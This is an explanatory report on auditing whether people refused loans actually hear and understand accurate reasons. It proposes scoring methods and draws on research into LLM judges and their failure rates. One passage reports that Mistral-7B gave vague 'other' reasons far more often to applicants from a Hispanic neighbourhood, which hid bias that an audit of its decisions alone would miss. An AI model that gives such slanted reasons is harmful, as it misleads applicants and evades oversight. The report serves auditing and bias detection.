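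**Privacy.** A bank that uses an outside company's language model may have to send that company part of the applicant's record. Smaller models can run on the bank's own computers, but those that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested made more errors. That gap may be closing. When Arunkumar V tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model that organisations can run themselves, on refusals with several reasons, it gave explanations that could lead to approval in 97% of cases. The figure was 58% without the text of the rules, so a private model still needs complete information about the decision.

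The bank can also withhold names, sex, race and age from the model. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to a girl when they labelled her a boy, and the difference between boys and girls disappeared when they withheld the label. Withholding such details did not stop weaker models from getting reasons wrong.

If a record shows that a bank officer confirmed a refusal without assessing it, the record could help the customer sue the bank. But good records can also protect a company, as when Goldman Sachs could explain its Apple Card decisions to New York's regulator. An organisation with something to hide benefits from incomplete records, so it is unlikely to keep full ones unless a regulator or court requires it.

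Staff who have to repeat approved wording may sound cold, and someone who has just lost her job may not be ready for percentages. The record should therefore settle the facts but let the officer decide how to conduct the conversation. He can apologise, stop when she is upset, answer her questions first or offer to call back tomorrow. He can put off the reasons until she is ready to hear them, but he can't replace them with others that are easier to hear.

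## Testing what the affected person was actually told

The handover record contains what the bank wants Dana to hear. Someone has to compare it with the letter, the call and her own account of both to find out what she heard.

Mistakes can enter an explanation before anyone passes it on. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had never checked that their method for selecting reasons gave accurate results, and examiners told them to test it. At a Federal Reserve webinar, examiners said lenders frequently fail to give accurate or sufficiently specific reasons, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2025).

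### Comparing the record with what arrived

An audit of the whole chain has four steps:

1. Draw cases at random from all refusals, not only from complaints, and don't tell relayers in advance which ones. With 100 calls, an auditor can estimate the share of customers who heard about the review team to within about 10 percentage points.
2. Retrieve the handover record that the relayer used, including the relayer's own reasons. The audit assumes that the source explanation was faithful to begin with.
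3. Collect the letter, a recording of the call and the person's own account. These show what the bank wrote, what the officer said and what she took away.
4. Split each version into single claims. Two people then independently mark every claim as kept, changed, lost or added.

The memory of the person who gave an explanation is a poor substitute for a recording. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians' recall of an interview agreed with the transcript on 87.1% of yes-or-no items. People may be worse at remembering how they explained things. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they asked patients to repeat information back 60% of the time but did so 2.5% of the time.

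A study of patient recall provides a model for collecting the affected person's own account. For *Factors associated with patient recall of key information* (2018), Laws, Lee and colleagues recorded 189 visits to heart and kidney clinics, listed the decisions made in each, and telephoned the patients about a week later. The caller first asked what they remembered, then prompted them about anything they had left out. Patients recalled 49% of the decisions accurately without help and another 36% after a prompt. They recalled the remaining 15% incorrectly or not at all.

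An auditor should score unprompted and prompted answers separately, because the difference is large. When Dana decides whether to appeal, she will have the letter but nobody to prompt her.

### Two scores for one call

Imagine that the officer tells Dana, "Your risk came out over our limit, mainly because of your card balances, and your recent credit applications counted too. Your income's also too low for another loan." The auditor compares this with five claims from her record and gives each a weight for how much it matters to her:

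| Claim in the record | Weight | Did Dana hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimated risk was over the bank's limit | 1 | Yes |
| Card balances were the main reason | 2 | Yes |
| Recent applications were the other reason | 2 | Yes |
| The balances came from a report dated 12 February | 3 | No |
| The lending review team can correct data and make exceptions | 2 | No |

The first score, survival, is the share of the record's claims that reached her. Three of five did, so survival is 0.60. The second score, support, is the share of the claims she heard that have a source in the record. She heard four, and the one about her income has no source, so support is 0.75.

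Either score is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An officer who mentioned only her card balances would score 1.00 for support but 0.20 for survival. One who gave all five claims and invented five more would score 1.00 for survival but 0.50 for support. The US rules on principal reasons, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, guard against both omitted and invented reasons.

A claim that changes when someone passes it on should lower both scores. If the officer had changed "over our limit" to "you wouldn't be able to repay", survival would have fallen to 0.40 and support to 0.50.

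Counting every claim equally ignores how much each one matters. With the weights in the table, the officer's survival score is 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Another officer might leave out the limit and the recent applications but mention the February report and the review team. He would also pass on three claims out of five, but his weighted survival would be 0.70, and Dana could find the old balance and have it corrected. Added claims need weights too, because a false remark about income that leads someone to work extra shifts should count more than one about how busy the bank is.

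Before listening to any calls, the auditor should set the weights with help from people who have been refused loans. A bank working alone could give a low weight to whatever it would rather not mention.

Weights also give officers less reason to recite everything. In Laws and colleagues' study, patients recalled a smaller share of the decisions when a visit produced more of them, and this was mainly true of patients with less education. An officer who read out the whole record could score 1.00 on the recording but much lower on Dana's account a week later.

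### How losses accumulate

A claim in Dana's record has to pass through three links: the software that condenses the record for the officer's screen, the officer, and Dana's memory. As an illustration, if each link preserves a claim with a probability of 0.8, the chance that it survives all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. This assumes that the links are independent, so surviving one makes a claim no more or less likely to survive the next.

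Real losses are probably less even. Suppose half the claims are simple and always survive, while the other half, such as dates and contact details, survive each link 60% of the time. The first link still keeps 80% of claims on average. After three links, 61% of all claims arrive, compared with 51% if losses were even, but only 22% of the dates and contact details that Dana needs for an appeal do.

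The first retelling may also lose far more than a fifth of the claims. In the chain that Moussaïd and colleagues presented as typical, only 13 of 30 survived it. If two more retellings each keep 80% of what is left, about 28% of the original claims reach the affected person. Speakers' opinions also affected what they passed on, so several claims can disappear together.

An auditor who scores only Dana's account will learn how much information was lost but not at which step. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed information through a chain of language models, tracked the text at every step, and had people evaluate the result. A bank could look for the loss in a similar way by saving the text on the officer's screen. If the report's date is already missing from that text, training the officer will not fix the omission.

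### Checking whether the person understood

Dana may remember the words of a claim without understanding it. In teach-back, the person explaining asks the listener to restate the information in her own words, then corrects any mistakes. An officer could say, "I want to be sure I explained that properly. How would you describe the reasons to a friend?"

The medical evidence for teach-back is mixed. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, considered it proven to improve patients' knowledge and ability to care for themselves. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* also found the most consistent benefits in these two areas, and less consistent effects on hospital readmission. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge.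 The meta-analysis did find that patients became more confident and followed advice better, though the certainty of the evidence was low or very low.

Those studies examined whether teach-back helps patients. An auditor using it as a measurement should write down the first answer before anyone corrects it, and compare it with the record. Dana could repeat "my income is too low" perfectly, and an officer who believed it himself would be satisfied. She could also repeat "recent inquiries" without knowing what an inquiry is.

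A prediction test catches some misunderstandings that teach-back misses. The auditor asks Dana whether the bank's current model would still put her over the limit if she earned $500 more a month, and whether it would if she made no new credit applications before August. The correct answers are yes to the first question and no to the second, which the bank can confirm by running the model. If Dana thinks higher earnings would help, she believes a false reason, whatever words she uses to explain it.

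Dana might still guess correctly, since each question has only two answers. The auditor can ask the same questions of people who know only that the bank refused the loan, and see how much better the customers do. The test also doesn't show whether Dana knows who made the decision or how to complain. For a patient, the test would show whether she understands what changes the software's estimate, which may differ from what would improve her health.

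### Finding reasons that nobody recorded

A letter will get perfect scores if it repeats a false reason from the record, such as "card balances" when the officer's real reason was the applicant's accent. Auditors can expose this by using pairs of test applicants who have the same finances but differ in one respect, and comparing the reasons they receive as well as the decisions.

*Hidden in the Reasons* shows why auditors should compare the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions themselves. It used 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the neighbourhood described. One language model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have found almost nothing. But when it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the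 originals and 7.7% of the versions moved to a mostly White neighbourhood. "Other" gives an applicant nothing specific to correct or dispute. Telling the four tested models to be fair made such gaps more common, so an auditor should repeat the test after any attempted fix.

These were small models working without human staff. A bank could test its officers by creating dummy applicants in its own system and having trained callers with different accents ask why it refused them. The bank or a regulator should run the test, because an outsider who applies with invented finances could be breaking the law. It would take many calls to tell whether an officer was prejudiced or just having a bad day, and trained callers cannot show how well a worried applicant would understand the explanation.

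Three other methods use real cases:

- **Relayers' edits.** Software can count which claims relayers remove from the drafted message or add to it. If many of them delete the same sentence, it may be badly written, or they may find it embarrassing. This method misses everything said aloud.
- **Differences between relayers.** If card balances lead in 60% of randomly assigned refusals, an accurate officer with 40 cases would usually cite them first in 45% to 75%. With 12 cases, the range widens to about 32% to 88%. Among 50 accurate officers, two or three would fall outside their range by chance, so an unusual figure justifies listening to calls, not disciplining anyone.
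- **Reasons that change on appeal.** The auditor checks whether the new reason was in the original record. The family in Arunkumar V's public housing example might hear about their assets the first time and their home the second. If the agency's file already mentioned the home, the first explanation was incomplete. If they bought it later, the agency has a new reason. If it appears in neither file, someone may have invented it. People who appeal aren't typical, so these cases can't show how common each problem is.

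### Using language models to match claims

Matching claims by hand is slow. In *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025), human coders had to reach 80% agreement in training before labeling recordings of 174 medical visits. A language model can instead list the claims in a transcript and judge which ones the record supports.

Some automated judges do about as well as people. The system in *VeriFact* (2025) matched the labels clinicians settled on for 88.8% of individual claims in medical summaries, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5%. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that assessed answers to surgical patients' questions agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that one human annotator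 found unsupported.

Other results are much worse. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could judge whether web pages supported the claims that cited them. The models caught between about 86% and nearly 100% of deliberately altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the pages did support. A judge that wrongly rejected officers' explanations this often would make honest officers look unreliable.

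*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts. In letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and instructions. The judge that caught the most agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it raised many false alarms. The researchers tested only open models because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies.

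An auditor can correct the judge's average score by having people recheck a random sample to measure its error rates. Suppose the sample shows that the judge misses 20% of surviving claims and wrongly counts 5% of lost claims as surviving. If the judge's average survival score is 0.50, the corrected figure is (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05), or 0.60. This corrects the average over a large group of calls but doesn't identify which officer's call the judge got wrong.

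The sample should test each part of the judge's job. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), human coders rejected only 1% of the treatments and resources that a judge had listed from 200 chatbot answers, but they found 64 that it had missed. If a judge misses a reason that an officer invented, that reason can't lower the officer's support score. The scores for survival and support can also differ in reliability. In *GRID* (2026), which covers security texts, people agreed with a judge on 91.4% of the items used to measure survival, but on only 80.6% of those used to measure support.

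Adding more judges may not help much. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence on 215 claims that people had already settled as true or false. On 26 of them, at least seven judges declined to give a verdict. A vote among judges would repeat their shared mistakes, so people still have to settle the doubtful cases.

When a model judges explanations, the question it is asked matters as much as the choice of model. Arunkumar V asked three model judges whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, including many that would have led to another refusal if followed. The judges did better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Given one explanation that would work and one that wouldn't, GPT-6 Luna rated the right one higher about 97% of the time, compared with 62% for the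 question about correctness. But the weakest judge reached only 67% even with the better question. A bank that has the model that made the decision can test the advice on it directly and doesn't need a judge.

### What monitoring costs

Recording calls is the most informative part of the audit and the most intrusive. Dana might mention her illness, which the bank would hold on file. The bank can limit the harm by asking for consent, deleting recordings that the auditor doesn't select, and keeping only the scored claims from the rest, but some people will still refuse. Of the 130 patients Laws and colleagues approached, 108 agreed to take part, and the doctors could switch the recorder off. If officers switch it off for their most difficult conversations, the audit will miss the calls where distortion is most likely.

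Recording can also change the conversation. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites a study of cancer consultations in which more patients asked for clarification when they knew they were being recorded, so recorded calls may go better than unrecorded ones. The paper also cites several studies in which patients remembered more if they could listen to the recording afterwards, so the bank could offer Dana a copy.

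Officers who know they are being scored may read the record aloud and avoid questions. Their survival and support scores would then rise even if customers understood less. Including the prediction test in the audit reveals this, because reading faster or more completely won't help a confused customer do better on it. The bank can also record all calls and choose later which to score, so that officers can't save their best behaviour for the scored calls, but it then has to protect more recordings.

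If nearly every officer fails to mention the review team, the bank should first check the screen they all use. Punishing individuals for low scores would encourage officers to read aloud, but an officer who repeatedly invents reasons does need correcting.

A small lender can start without recording anyone. It could compare 50 letters with the matching records, then phone 20 willing customers a week after the refusal and ask why the lender refused them and what would change the result. If several mention income and the model never used it, the lender knows something is going wrong, but it would need recordings to tell whether the officers cited income or the customers assumed it was the reason.
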